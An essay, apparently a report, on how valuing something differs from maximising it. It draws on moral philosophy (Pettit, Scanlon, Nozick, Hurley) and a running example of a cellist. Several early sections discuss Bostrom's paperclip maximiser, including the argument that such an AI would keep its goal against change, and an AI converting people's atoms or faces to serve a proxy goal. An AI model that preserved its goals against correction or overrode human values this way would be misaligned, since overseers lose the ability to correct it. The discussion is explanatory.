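# From valuing something to optimising for it at the expense of everything else

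## The difference between valuing something and optimising for it

Valuing something means having lasting feelings about it, lasting motives to act on its account, and a habit of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Optimising for something, or maximising it, means choosing an option that scores at least as high on some measure of it as every other available option. Most people value many things and optimise for hardly any of them. This report is about what it takes, beyond valuing a thing, for an agent to pursue it at the expense of everything else, and whether the agent could be right to do so. These questions belong to moral philosophy and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes). They also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because a machine could in principle have only one goal.

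Marta, for example, values music, her friends and her health. She has about twenty-five free hours a week, and for years she has spent fifteen of them on the cello, six with friends and four swimming. Then she starts spending all twenty-five hours on the cello. She stops swimming, and her friends eventually stop inviting her out.

She valued music while she was still swimming, so the fact that she values it can't by itself explain the change. Saying that she values music more than anything else explains little more, since she might have said that in the earlier years too. That ranking settles what she would keep if she could keep only one thing, and she wasn't in that position. Something else must have happened. Perhaps she has an audition in six weeks. Perhaps a teacher persuaded her that serious musicians give everything, or she set herself a target of practice hours and stopped paying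 attention to anything else. Or she may have lost interest in her friends, in which case she no longer values all three things. Some of these explanations should worry the people around her more than others.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) imagined a far more extreme case, in which a superintelligence's only goal is to make "as many paperclips as possible". A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

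The paperclip machine has only one goal from the start, and that goal already includes the words "as many as possible". It does not begin by merely liking paperclips and later go too far. Bostrom also argues that the goal would not change. An agent judges every option, including changing its own goals, by the goals it has at the time. Giving up its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would keep it. Bostrom limits this argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal. He notes that humans have competing drives, plans and ideals, and may not have a top goal at all, so the reasoning "need not apply" to them.

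None of this is a flaw in the thought experiment, because Bostrom wanted to show that artificial intellects need not share human motives, and a stipulated goal is enough for that. He also recommended building a superintelligence with a single top goal, friendliness, and thought that at least all humans should get a significant share of its beneficence. So even on his account, what the single goal includes matters a great deal.

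Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who used the paperclip example at about the same time, has since drawn a different lesson from it. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the community site LessWrong, he meant it as a case in which humans give the AI some other goal and the AI's internal processes converge on one that looks arbitrary to us. In Bostrom's version, the designers write down the wrong goal. In both versions, human life, learning and joy have no place in the machine's goal.

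Marta and the paperclip maximiser therefore raise separate questions. Friends and health are among Marta's own values, so the question is what led her to neglect them. The paperclip maximiser has no other final goals to neglect, but it destroys what everyone else values, which raises the question of whether anything could justify an agent in doing that. These questions are easy to confuse because in both cases a single pursuit has displaced everything else, but answering one doesn't answer the other. The audition might fully explain Marta's week without settling whether she wronged a friend who was counting on her. And a proof that no agent owes anything to other people's values would give Marta no reason to give up her own swimming.

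### Final value, preference and utility

Some things matter for what they bring about. Why exercise? Because it promotes health. And what is good about health? One can name something further, but sooner or later the answer has to be that some thing just is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses chains of questions like this to introduce the distinction. What stands at the end of the chain has final value, which is value for its own sake, and what comes earlier has instrumental value, as a means. One thing can have both. (Many philosophers write "intrinsic value" for the same idea. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard prefers "final", since a thing may be worth having for its own sake because of its history or its relations to other things, and not only because of what it is in itself.)

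If Marta swam only to keep her back strong enough for the cello, ten minutes of exercises at home might work just as well, and she would lose nothing she cares about by giving up the pool. If she values her health for its own sake, the loss is real however well she plays. Most philosophers have thought that many things are valuable for their own sake. William Frankena's list of final goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces as one of the most comprehensive, includes life, consciousness, knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It also includes aesthetic experience, friendship and health.

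A person can value one thing on its own, but a preference always compares two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. Its example is a choice among building designs, where one may be the cheapest, another the best looking and a third the safest in a fire. Similarly, Marta prefers practising on Saturday to dinner with friends as far as music goes, but prefers the dinner as far as friendship goes. Valuing music gives her only the first of these partial preferences. What she does depends on how she combines it with the others, so "she values music" does not fully explain her choice.

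A utility function is a way of writing preferences down as numbers. It assigns a number to each option so that

u(A) > u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B.

Suppose Marta prefers her old week (fifteen hours of cello, six with friends, four of swimming) to the all-cello week, and the all-cello week to one with five hours of cello, twelve with friends and eight of swimming. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 90, 7 and 1, because in the simplest version only the order counts. Richer versions also record how strong the preferences are. Such numbers exist only if the preferences meet certain conditions. The numbers don't measure pleasure or hours of music, although economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure and some moral philosophers still do.

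Maximising always means maximising some measure, so one should ask which. Marta is a maximiser whether she picks the week with the highest utility or the week with the most cello, but she goes back to swimming only in the first case. Orthodox decision theory requires only that she maximise utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability, as judged by that agent. "A rational agent maximises utility" therefore doesn't imply "a rational agent gets as much as it can of the thing it cares about", because the two claims use different measures.

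### Four ways of disregarding something

Suppose an agent acts as though some thing did not matter. At least four different states of affairs could lie behind that:

- The agent does not value the thing. The paperclip maximiser takes a city apart for its metal, and the people in it count for nothing either way.
- The agent values the thing, but something else outweighs it. Marta skips swimming for six weeks because of an audition, and misses it.
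- The agent values the thing but left it out when stating its goal. Marta asks her teacher for whatever timetable will make her play best by June, forgets to mention her friends, and gets a timetable without a free evening in it.
- The agent refuses to weigh the thing at all. Marta vows that no friendship will ever count as a reason against practising.

On an ordinary Saturday these cases look the same, because in each one Marta practises while her friends eat without her. They differ if one of the friends is in hospital. If the audition merely outweighed her friendships, Marta goes to the hospital, because her friend's need now outweighs practising. If she forgot to mention her friends, the timetable still has her practising, but she drops it as soon as she notices. If she took the vow and keeps it, she goes on practising, though she may be miserable about it. If she no longer cares about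 her friends, she also goes on practising, but without being miserable.

Each case therefore has a different explanation and is open to different fair criticisms. If the agent doesn't value a thing, one has to ask where its goals came from, and it is wrong to call the agent careless or cruel. In a list of theses to which the economist Caplan (2016) replied, Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate you. It could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips. The same list includes the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that intelligence can serve any goal. A critic of such an agent has to argue that it ought to value something it doesn't. If one value outweighs another, the critic can say that the agent got the weights or the facts wrong. Perhaps two swims a week would have done the audition no harm. An omission is the easiest to criticise,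 because the agent will agree as soon as it sees the result. Refusal is harder to assess, since some refusals are admirable. A judge who won't let friendship with the defendant count for anything is doing her job, so criticism of a refusal has to address the rule and its scope. Someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda is unable to compare them, which is different from refusing to.

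One case can fall under two of these headings, depending on whose values we consider. Bostrom's programmers presumably value human life but left it out of the goal they wrote, and their machine never valued it. Similarly, the LessWrong wiki entry describes an AI with a milder-looking goal, to increase the number of smiles as a stand-in for human happiness, which might rearrange people's faces. The designers' mistake is an omission, while the AI has no concern beyond its goal.

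With real people, it is often disputed whether someone values a thing or optimises for it. In an essay about the effective altruism movement, whose members try to help others as effectively as they can, Greenberg and Ace say that people sometimes put their most important value above all the others and neglect the rest. Their main example is the person who claims to value only utility, meaning happiness minus suffering, summed over everyone. They think this claim is very probably false as a description of anybody's mind. Would you let someone you love suffer terribly in return for a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering? The gamble would spare 1.01 people on average and harm only one, yet almost nobody feels that it is a good trade. They conclude that people who say they value only utility have left things out when stating what they value, and that this leads to burnout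 and to less of what they themselves care about.

Readers of the essay explained the neglect differently. One replied that a person may have several values but endorse acting on only some of them, so they would be neglecting the rest for a reason. The same reader added that even someone with many values may find that welfare outweighs the others, because it matters so much to people and a donor can do so much about it. Another, who believes in objective moral truth, called preferences that run counter to happiness irrational, like wanting to sit and count blades of grass. Greenberg and Ace's psychological claim seems likely enough, though it rests on thought experiments, an argument from evolution and Greenberg's own acquaintance with burnt-out altruists rather than on measurement. But it doesn't refute these replies, because the fact that a person has a value doesn't show how much weight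 it should get.

### The steps from valuing a thing to pursuing only that thing

How could one argue from "Marta values music" to "Marta should give music every free hour"? With x for whatever the agent values, the argument needs five premises:

1. x gives the agent reasons.
2. Those reasons are reasons to produce x.
3. More x is always better than less.
4. The agent must choose the option with the most x.
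5. Nothing else weighs enough to change the choice.

Only the first is part of valuing itself, since an agent that never treated music as a reason for anything would hardly count as valuing it. The second goes further than valuing requires. Some people value for its own sake the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. They have reason to preserve it and perhaps to go and see it, but not to produce more pens, and no new pen could be the one Lincoln used. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, call it a mistake to believe that the appropriate responses to value must consist in preferring or promoting. Similarly, caring about a friend is mostly a matter of how one treats her, and only occasionally a reason to make more friends.

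Someone may accept that music is worth producing but reject the third premise because she thinks a sixth hour of practice on a tired hand adds nothing. Or she may agree that more would be better but deny that she has to aim for the most. Philosophers and economists call this satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough by some standard even though a better one is available.

Even if Marta accepts the first four premises in full, they don't justify the all-cello week, because each is as plausible for friendship as it is for music. If x is "time with friends", the same reasoning implies that she should spend all twenty-five hours with her friends, and if x is "health", that she should spend them all in the pool. She can't do all three, so believing that values call for maximising, however strongly, gives her no reason to choose music over the other things she values. That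 choice depends on the fifth premise, which is a claim about everything else in her life.

In the paperclip case, all the premises are stipulated. "As many as possible" means that the goal is to produce paperclips, that more are better and that only the most will do, and "sole goal" covers the rest. For an agent with several values, the fifth premise needs separate support, and whether it is true depends on which of the four kinds of disregard is involved. If Marta has stopped caring about her friends and her health, the premise is true of her, at least as regards her own values. If the audition outweighs them, the premise is true for six weeks. If she has taken a vow, she has decided to act as though the premise were true, and may or may not have had good reason to. If she only forgot to mention her friends to her teacher, the premise is false, but she can't find that out from the timetable.

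## What valuing something asks of an agent

Either of two claims could justify the step from valuing music to having reason to bring more of it into the world. One is that valuing a thing requires wanting more of it. The other is that the right response to anything of value is to produce as much of it as possible. Hardly anyone defends the claim about valuing. The claim about value has able defenders, and their case depends a good deal on whose point of view one takes.

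### What valuing consists of

People want many things they don't value. David Lewis (1989) gave the example of a thoughtful addict who craves his drug and hates himself for craving it. Lewis concluded that "valuing is just desiring to desire" (quoted in Tenen, 2022, *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*). The addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it, so he doesn't value it. On some days, Marta may not feel like practising but wish that she did. On Lewis's view, she still values playing.

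Wanting to want something may not be enough to value it, though. Harry Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving himself to understand them better. He wants to desire the drug but doesn't value it. Lewis could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing something requires wanting the desire for its own sake.

The philosopher of action Michael Bratman holds that, roughly, a person values something when she has a settled policy of giving it weight as a reason in deciding what to do. Suppose two brothers feel the same urge to get even with a neighbour, but only one treats it as a reason for revenge. The other gives it no weight in his decisions, so he doesn't value getting even, however strong the urge is. But a policy can last longer than the feelings that went with it. A retired critic might go on planning his week around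 concerts long after they have stopped moving him, and it is at least doubtful that he still values them.

Samuel Scheffler's account of 2010 makes room for both the feelings and the reasons. As Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets it out, someone who values a thing for its own sake meets four conditions:

- She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
- She is prone to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances.
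- She experiences those emotions as appropriate.
- She tends to treat certain facts about it as reasons when they bear on a decision.

An opera lover, for instance, is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather stops a performance. Neither feeling embarrasses her, and she gives opera some priority when she plans her month.

Rossi and Christine Tappolet reject all these accounts, whether they appeal to desire, belief, caring or a mixture. They argue that to value a thing is to have a particular sentiment towards it. A sentiment is, roughly, a standing disposition to feel various emotions about the thing depending on how it fares. There are therefore as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. If love and admiration are different sentiments, then Marta values her friend Anna, whom she loves, differently from Bach, whom she admires, and one shouldn't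 expect both attitudes to lead to the same sort of action.

### Valuing a thing without believing it valuable

A person can easily believe that something is valuable without valuing it. Kubala cites Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's example of the Icelandic sagas, which a person can judge to be valuable without being emotionally invested in them. This need not be irrational, because valuing takes feeling and time, which are limited, while people can judge any number of things to be good. Marta may consider gardening as worthwhile as swimming and never think about it again.

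Kubala's own thesis is the converse, that a person can value something without believing it is valuable. In his main example, Rafael thinks that professional sport is a waste of time, that the players earn too much, and that the rivalries sometimes turn violent. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the German players. When Spain scores in the final, he is frustrated and feels no shame about it. He meets every condition on Scheffler's list except the belief that football is valuable. When someone points this out and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no.

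Perhaps what Rafael values is the excitement of a city during a tournament, and he does believe that to be valuable. One could find out by watching him once the tournament is over. Kubala doubts that this explanation will cover every case, and gives another example of a viewer who would be upset if the network cancelled a trashy television show. She admits that other shows would probably relax her more, so she isn't watching it merely to relax. One might suggest that she believes, deep down, that the show is good. Kubala replies that the only evidence for such a hidden belief would be her feelings and habits, in which case they explain the belief rather than the other way round.

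This won't convince everyone, since a viewer who thinks that the cancellation merits sadness has arguably already granted the show some worth. But if Kubala is right, one argument for moving from valuing to maximising fails. The argument is that "this is good, so a world with more of it is better", and neither Rafael nor the viewer accepts that the thing they value is good. A person can value something without having an opinion on whether the world would be better with more of it.

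### Whether valuing a thing means wanting more of it

None of the accounts above requires the valuer to seek more of the thing. If valuing is desiring to desire, what it requires depends on what the desire is for. Someone may want to want to sit with his dying father, which doesn't involve increasing any quantity. If valuing is a policy of giving something weight, the policy still has to specify what the weight counts in favour of. Scheffler's condition about reasons mentions only certain kinds of facts. A good production in town is a reason for an opera lover to buy a ticket, but the number of operas performed worldwide need not be a reason for her to do anything. Many sentiments, such as love and respect, are directed at a particular person.

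Philip Pettit has defended consequentialism (the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences) for some thirty years, but he doesn't think that valuing something requires seeking more of it. In *A Morality Fit for Humans* (2023), he says that people value what they desire reliably enough to commit themselves to acting on the desire and to keep to it when temptations arise. His examples are losing weight, working steadily and sticking by one's friends. Only losing weight involves an amount, and a sensible person doesn't want to lose as much as possible.

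Pettit also stresses that much valuing attaches to particular people. If I love Mary, I value her welfare in particular, not just the welfare of whoever I happen to love. He imagines a neuron-for-neuron replica of me in a world without Mary. The replica could share my general concern for loved ones but could not value Mary's welfare, because that depends on her existing. I can make Mary's life go better, but I can't produce more Marys, and someone just like her would be no substitute.

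People who value a quantity, such as the total happiness in the world, seem to be an exception, because they do want there to be more of it. But they want more because the thing they value is a quantity. Valuing a friend or a cello in the same way doesn't make someone want more of them. A weaker claim does seem true of valuing in general. Scheffler has suggested that it is hard to understand someone who values things but sees no reason to preserve any of them. If Marta left her cello in a damp cellar, we would doubt that she valued it. But a reason to keep the cello, like a reason to keep Lincoln's pen, isn't a reason to acquire a second one.

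### Promoting a value and honouring it

The fact that something is valuable might still require an agent to bring about more of it. Suppose that non-violence is a value, and the only one at stake. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, describes two pacifists who agree on this. One honours non-violence by refusing to use violence himself, even if the result is more violence in the world. (Pettit later calls this "instantiating" the value.) The other promotes non-violence. He wants as little violence as possible overall, and would fight a war to end all wars if it would work. The two will often act alike. Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

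Consequentialists hold that the right choice is always one that best promotes what is valuable. They can count loyalty and respect as values, as well as happiness. Their opponents hold that agents should honour at least some values, even when doing so means those values are realised less overall.

T. M. Scanlon uses friendship to argue that valuing something involves more than promoting it. Suppose Anna has told Marta a secret, and Marta could create five new friendships among lonely neighbours by passing it on. If valuing friendship means only promoting it, and every friendship counts equally, Marta should betray Anna. Scanlon says of such cases that we "would not say that it showed how much a person valued friendship" (quoted in Hurka 2006, *Value and Friendship*). He accepts that someone who values friendship has some reason to make new friends and to encourage friendships among others.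 But he thinks she will primarily see herself as having reasons to be a good friend to her existing friends, which includes being loyal to them, caring about their interests and spending time with them.

### Respect, care and keeping what exists

Scanlon argued against what he called the teleological view, according to which only states of affairs have value and the only fitting response to their value is to promote it. He thought this view plausible for pleasure and pain, since if pain is bad, there should be less of it, but wrong for friendship and scientific knowledge. Similarly, he thought that people who appreciate the value of human life see reasons not to destroy lives, to protect them and to want them to go well, but that these don't amount to a strong reason to create as many lives as possible.

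In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value different things in different ways, such as love, respect, admiration and mere use, and that a person acts well when her actions adequately express these attitudes. On this view, the primary objects of value are mostly people and things, and states of affairs matter because the people and things do. For example, Marta wants Anna to recover from an illness because she cares about Anna, rather than caring about Anna because she wants recoveries to happen. An instruction to maximise the number of good states of affairs therefore treats them as primary and omits the reason people wanted them.

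G. A. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a library could pulp a medieval manuscript and get a slightly finer one in return. If only the amount of value matters, the library should make the trade, and trade again whenever a better offer comes. Cohen thought that anyone who reasons this way has stopped valuing the manuscript and values only what it contributes to a total. He distinguished keeping something because it is valuable from keeping it out of personal attachment, such as his own attachment to an old eraser that he didn't want to exchange for a better one. He also thought other reasons could outweigh the reason to keep things, so a great enough improvement or need could justify the loss.

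Cohen's claim fits manuscripts and old colleges well, but it doesn't fit everything that people value for its own sake. As Tenen points out, some philosophers hold that a pleasure is good for its own sake and that another exactly like it would do just as well. Tenen also gives an example of the reverse, in which Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited. She values it only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring will do. So whether someone values a thing for its own sake doesn't determine whether it is replaceable.

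A promoter might also try to accommodate Cohen's point by adding the survival of old things to what she promotes. She would then refuse the library's trade, but she would demolish one old library to save two. Many people who share Cohen's feelings might reluctantly accept demolishing one to save two. So his disagreement with the maximiser may be at least partly about what is valuable, and not only about how to respond to it.

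### The case for promoting value

Critics object that promoters make bad friends. The abstract of *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* states the objection that such a friend will abandon you the minute she can do more good without you. Kapur (1991), in *Consequentialism and Friendship*, makes a related point about friendships that people value for their own sakes, in which one loves the friend as an essential part of one's ends and not mainly as a means to another end.

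The usual reply separates the standard that makes an act right from the thoughts an agent should have while acting. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024), the standard is to maximise expected neutral value, not merely to satisfice. But if agents do more good by thinking about something else, they should do that. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's remark that no sound utilitarian ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal".

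Pettit adds that people can give certain goods only if they have the right disposition. If I help you because doing so improves the world, you get my help but not my friendship. To give you friendship, I must be ready to help because you are my friend, in a range of circumstances where helping would serve no wider purpose. Consequentialists who count friendship as a good therefore have reason to want people to have this disposition. This makes the theory seem much less cold, but it doesn't quite settle whether valuing something leads to optimising for it at the expense of everything else. There may still be a point at which the agent ought to drop the disposition and calculate, and philosophers disagree about where it lies.

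Pettit's argument for promoting values starts from neutral values, which anybody could treat as values whoever they are and whomever they are connected with. Suppose that respect is such a value, and someone tells me to treat people with respect even when this means less respect in the world overall. Pettit replies that this advice effectively gives me a different goal, my own delivery of respect, which isn't neutral because it refers to me. So anyone who thinks that only neutral values determine what is right has no basis for telling agents to honour a value when acting otherwise would promote it more.

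In the paper of 2000, he supports this with an argument from universalisability, the requirement that what is right for one agent is right for anyone in the same circumstances. Take Ruth, a pacifist who honours non-violence:

1. Ruth thinks it right for her to refuse to fight.
2. Her being Ruth can't be what makes it right, so she must think it right for anyone in her position to refuse.
3. To judge an act right is to accept that there is good reason to prefer that it happens.
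4. She therefore has reason to prefer that she refuses, and also reason to prefer, of each other person, that he or she refuses.
5. By taking up arms she could deter a thousand others from doing so, and she can't satisfy both preferences.
6. If she puts her own refusal ahead of a thousand others, she treats the fact that she is Ruth as important after all.

Pettit sets aside the objection that Ruth would be meddling in other people's lives, since he is asking what she should do when no other values are in play. He does describe a way out for her, which is to treat "right" as she treats "prudent". If you save for your old age, I can agree that this is prudent for you and have no reason to care whether you do it. Ruth can likewise say that refusing is right relative to her, and gives only her a reason to want her refusal. Pettit calls the drawback of this "substantial" but doesn't claim that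 it rules the option out. Whether Ruth should accept it depends on what she thinks moral talk is for. If she goes from door to door urging others not to fight, she seems to be giving them something to care about besides their own conduct, and it will be awkward for her to say that their fighting gives her nothing to regret.

Hurka offers the promoter a different way to deal with Anna's secret. He argues that most of what friends do for each other comes from caring about goods in each other's lives, such as happiness, knowledge and success, so friendship is a good that consists mainly in attitudes to other goods. He also claims that a friend's happiness has more value from my point of view than a stranger's, because of the history we share, and that an attitude always has less value than its object, perhaps a quarter as much.

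Suppose that, from Marta's point of view, a certain amount of happiness is worth 40 if it is Anna's and 10 if it is a stranger's. A neighbour who comes to care about that much happiness in another neighbour's life adds a quarter of 10, or 2.5. All these figures are invented except the quarter. Each friendship involves two people, so it adds 5, counting only the caring. Five new friendships add 25, while betraying Anna loses 40, so Marta should keep the secret, even though she is promoting value throughout. Nine new friendships would add 45, and she should then tell. Hurka accepts that the priority of one's friends isn't absolute. He also lets the promoter recognise rules against lying and cheating that don't rest on value at all, which would protect Anna further.

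Hurka concludes that friendship can't settle whether promoting value is the only fitting response to it, though he thinks the teleological view may well be false for other reasons. A better test, which removes Marta's own ties, is whether someone may wreck one friendship to create five when she knows none of the people involved. Some philosophers will say no, because the value of friendship calls for respect as well as promotion. Others will say yes, and Scanlon's original case gives them little reason to change their minds, since much of its force comes from Anna being Marta's friend.

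Even if Pettit's argument succeeds, it applies only to neutral values and to what is morally right. He doesn't say that Marta must maximise whatever she values, and much of what people value isn't neutral in his sense. He also thinks that people value many things for their own sakes, so the promoter he describes has many things to promote. Sometimes, he thinks, there is no definite answer as to which option is best.

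### One violation to prevent five

The dispute is sharpest over rights. Suppose an agent can stop five murders, but only by committing one. If murder is so terrible, how can it be wrong to reduce the number of murders? A defender of rights can't easily answer that rights don't matter enough, because refusing leads to more rights violations than committing the murder does.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed that rights are side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of violations. He saw that the latter would allow a town to punish a man it knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people. A side constraint works like a rule of chess, where a player may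 not move a rook diagonally even to prevent five illegal moves later.

Nozick's reason for the constraints was that people are separate individuals. When one person accepts a painful operation for the sake of her later health, the one who suffers also gains. When a town punishes an innocent man to save others, he bears the cost and they get the benefit, and there is no larger being that comes out ahead. To use him in this way is to ignore the fact that his is the only life he has. (Nozick left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.)

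This explains well why one may not simply add up gains and losses across people. It explains less well why the separateness of the one should count for more than that of the five. A defender of constraints has to add that we owe each person a duty not to use him, and that the agent who refuses hasn't used anybody. Critics will reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Hurka mentions another basis for constraints, which is that the reason not to destroy a value is stronger than the reason to promote it. On that view, I have some reason to share useful information with you and a stronger reason not to ruin your knowledge by lying to you. That makes constraints less mysterious, though a promoter will ask why destroying is worse than failing to save when the loss is the same.

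Hurley argues in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that the promoter's challenge combines two claims. The first is that a world in which people respect more rights is, other things equal, a better world. The second is that the right act is whatever brings about the better world. Many people who believe in rights accept the first claim, and the challenge is persuasive because it slides from the first to the second. But suppose the value is Kantian respect, which includes the demand that nobody treat another person as a mere means to the overall good. Someone who takes that value into account when ranking worlds has already accepted a limit on what anyone may do to improve the world. For her, the higher ranking of the world with one murder shows only that it would be good if fewer people were murdered, which she already accepted.

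### Restating every moral view as maximising

Consequentialists have a bolder response to constraints, which is to incorporate them by "consequentialising" the rival moral view. They restate the view so that it requires agents to bring about the outcome that comes highest in some ranking. Hurley quotes Douglas Portmore's method, which is to take whatever the rival theorist thinks is relevant to the rightness of acts and insist that it is relevant to the ranking of outcomes. Portmore and James Dreier claim that every remotely plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every act.

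A constraint against violating rights can serve as an example. Let m be the number of rights that I violate now and n the number that other people will violate, and let me maximise

V = −10m − n.

If I violate one right to prevent five violations by others, V is −10. If I refrain, it is −5, so someone who maximises V will refrain, as the constraint requires. If the number prevented were eleven, refraining would score −11 and I should violate the right. A believer in an absolute constraint would object to that, but her view can be represented by a different ranking, in which a single violation by me now is worse than any number by others. The word "now" matters because, if m counted my violations over a whole lifetime, maximising V would require me to violate one right today whenever this would stop me from violating two next year. Hurley credits Jennie Louise and others with the solution,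 which is to make the ranking depend on the time as well as on the person.

The restatement works for at least a wide range of views, though Campbell Brown has argued that some views can't be restated this way. If the rival to maximising is itself a form of maximising, consequentialism may seem to be established without further argument. That impression usually rests on two thoughts: that it can never be wrong to do what is best, and that an explanation of why an act is right should mention something good about it.

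Hurley argues that the restated views have trouble with both. On these views, when I refuse to violate one right to prevent five violations, the outcome is better *relative to* me, even though it isn't better overall and may well be worse for me. Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for" but not this third notion, so he doesn't see why it should seem wrong to do what is worse in that sense. The views also have trouble with explanation. I could first settle which acts are wrong and then rank their outcomes to match, but the ranking wouldn't explain any of my verdicts. Dreier gives up the claim that the ranking explains why acts are right, but still thinks it is always permissible to do what is best.

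Hurley's main objection is that the trick also works in reverse. His "deontologising" recipe takes whatever a consequentialist thinks relevant to ranking outcomes and treats it as relevant to ranking acts, so that the best act is the one with the best reasons behind it. A utilitarian can accept this and add that the only good reasons for an act concern the happiness it produces. Ruth would say that some of the best reasons concern what an agent does to people. Both agree that one should do what it is best to do, which is close to a platitude. They disagree about whether the best thing to do is always to produce the best outcome, and that disagreement remains whichever recipe one follows. Hurley concludes that being able to restate a view as maximising doesn't support consequentialism. He seems right, since one could equally use his recipe to classify everyone as a deontologist.

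The restatement also doesn't settle what an agent should care about. An agent can maximise a ranking that puts Marta's old week at the top, one that puts the all-cello week there, or one that depends only on the number of paperclips. The recipe will turn a person into a maximiser whether they keep every promise or none. A ranking puts twenty-five hours of cello first only if it gives Marta's friends and her health very little weight or none. Those weights come from whatever view one starts with, so the recipe can't be a reason for choosing them.

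## Whether a value must be maximised

A reason to bring about more of something isn't yet a requirement to bring about the most. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity is promoting other people's welfare, and so is someone who gives half. The usual argument that a promoter may not stop short has three premises. Let x be something the agent is right to promote:

1. More x is better than less.
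2. The better of two options has stronger reasons behind it.
3. It is irrational to choose against the stronger reasons.

It follows that an agent who knowingly settles for less x than they could have is irrational. Slote (1985) observes in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* that philosophers usually take this kind of conclusion for granted when only a person's own good is at stake. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick assumed it, and so did John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism.

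The word "better" can change its meaning between the first premise and the second. More cello is better for Marta's music, but the week she has stronger reasons to choose is the one that is better all things considered, and that week may include swimming. The argument is stronger where more x doesn't reduce anything else that matters, so it makes sense to test it there first.

### Values with a right amount

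For some values the first premise is false even when more would be free. A body temperature of 37 degrees is better than 35, but 41 is dangerous. A soup can have too little salt or too much. With t for body temperature, a crude measure of how well things are going might be

u = −(t − 37)².

Suppose a person values her body temperature, t degrees Celsius, according to the function u = −(t − 37)². This is 0 at 37 degrees, −1 at 36 or 38, and −16 at 41. If she maximises u, she keeps her temperature at 37, but if she maximises t, she dies of fever. Many things people care about seem to be similar, in that people need some of them but can have too much. A teenager needs some of his parents' attention, for example, but too much would make him miserable.

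How a good is spread can matter as well as how much of it there is. Slote mentions proposals by Amartya Sen and Charles Fried that a life goes better, other things equal, if its satisfactions are spread more evenly over time. A person who accepts this might give up some total satisfaction to avoid one miserable decade. She would still be choosing the life she thinks best, even though another life would contain more satisfaction.

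A maximiser can agree with all of this. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, points out that a consequentialist who values equality counts it as part of what makes an outcome good, and then maximises the goodness of the whole outcome. The fact that some things have a right amount is a good reason not to maximise temperature, salt or hours of practice, but it doesn't settle whether one must choose the best option once everything has been counted. People can also become obsessed with hitting the right amount. A man who takes his temperature every ten minutes to keep it at exactly 37.0 degrees is maximising its closeness to 37.

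### Stopping the search, and not calculating at all

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they can't survey every option. Someone selling a house, for example, doesn't know what offers will come next month. He can set an aspiration level, meaning a price that would satisfy him, and accept the first offer that reaches it. Waiting and finding out more both take time or money, so this may be the best he can do once he accounts for them. If so, he is still maximising.

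Slote reports that some of the economists went a little further and held that a firm might want only a satisfactory return or market share, regardless of the cost of finding out more. But Simon also said that a firm which knows of several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of them. His house-seller takes £300,000 today instead of waiting for a possible £310,000, but not if someone else is already offering £310,000 on equally firm terms.

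A maximiser can also have reason not to calculate. Pettit's defence of consequentialist friends relies on a distinction the philosopher Peter Railton drew in 1984 between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for deciding what to do. In Railton's example, Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities and usually see each other every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip. The fare could have helped to pay for a well in a village short of water, so by the consequentialist standard the trip may have been wrong. But if Juan weighed every visit against a well, he would be a different kind of husband and might do less good over his whole life.

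Suppose, using invented figures, that if Juan calculated each time, he would find five trips a year that he ought to skip, and that skipping each one would add 2 units of good, for a total gain of 10. If the habit of calculating did 30 units of damage to his marriage and to everything he does with Linda's support, he should not acquire it. By the same standard, then, he ought to skip the five trips but remain the sort of person who makes them. *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (McElwee, 2020) describes Robert Adams's similar point that the best motives a person could have may sometimes lead to acts that aren't the best. Julia Driver suggests that we can ease the tension by judging the act and the motives separately.

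Railton's distinction therefore explains how a maximiser can go for months without thinking about maximising, but it doesn't permit anyone to fall short of the maximum. The five trips are still wrong by that standard. Railton also expects Juan to change his way of life if he comes to believe that it isn't morally defensible.

### Turning down something better

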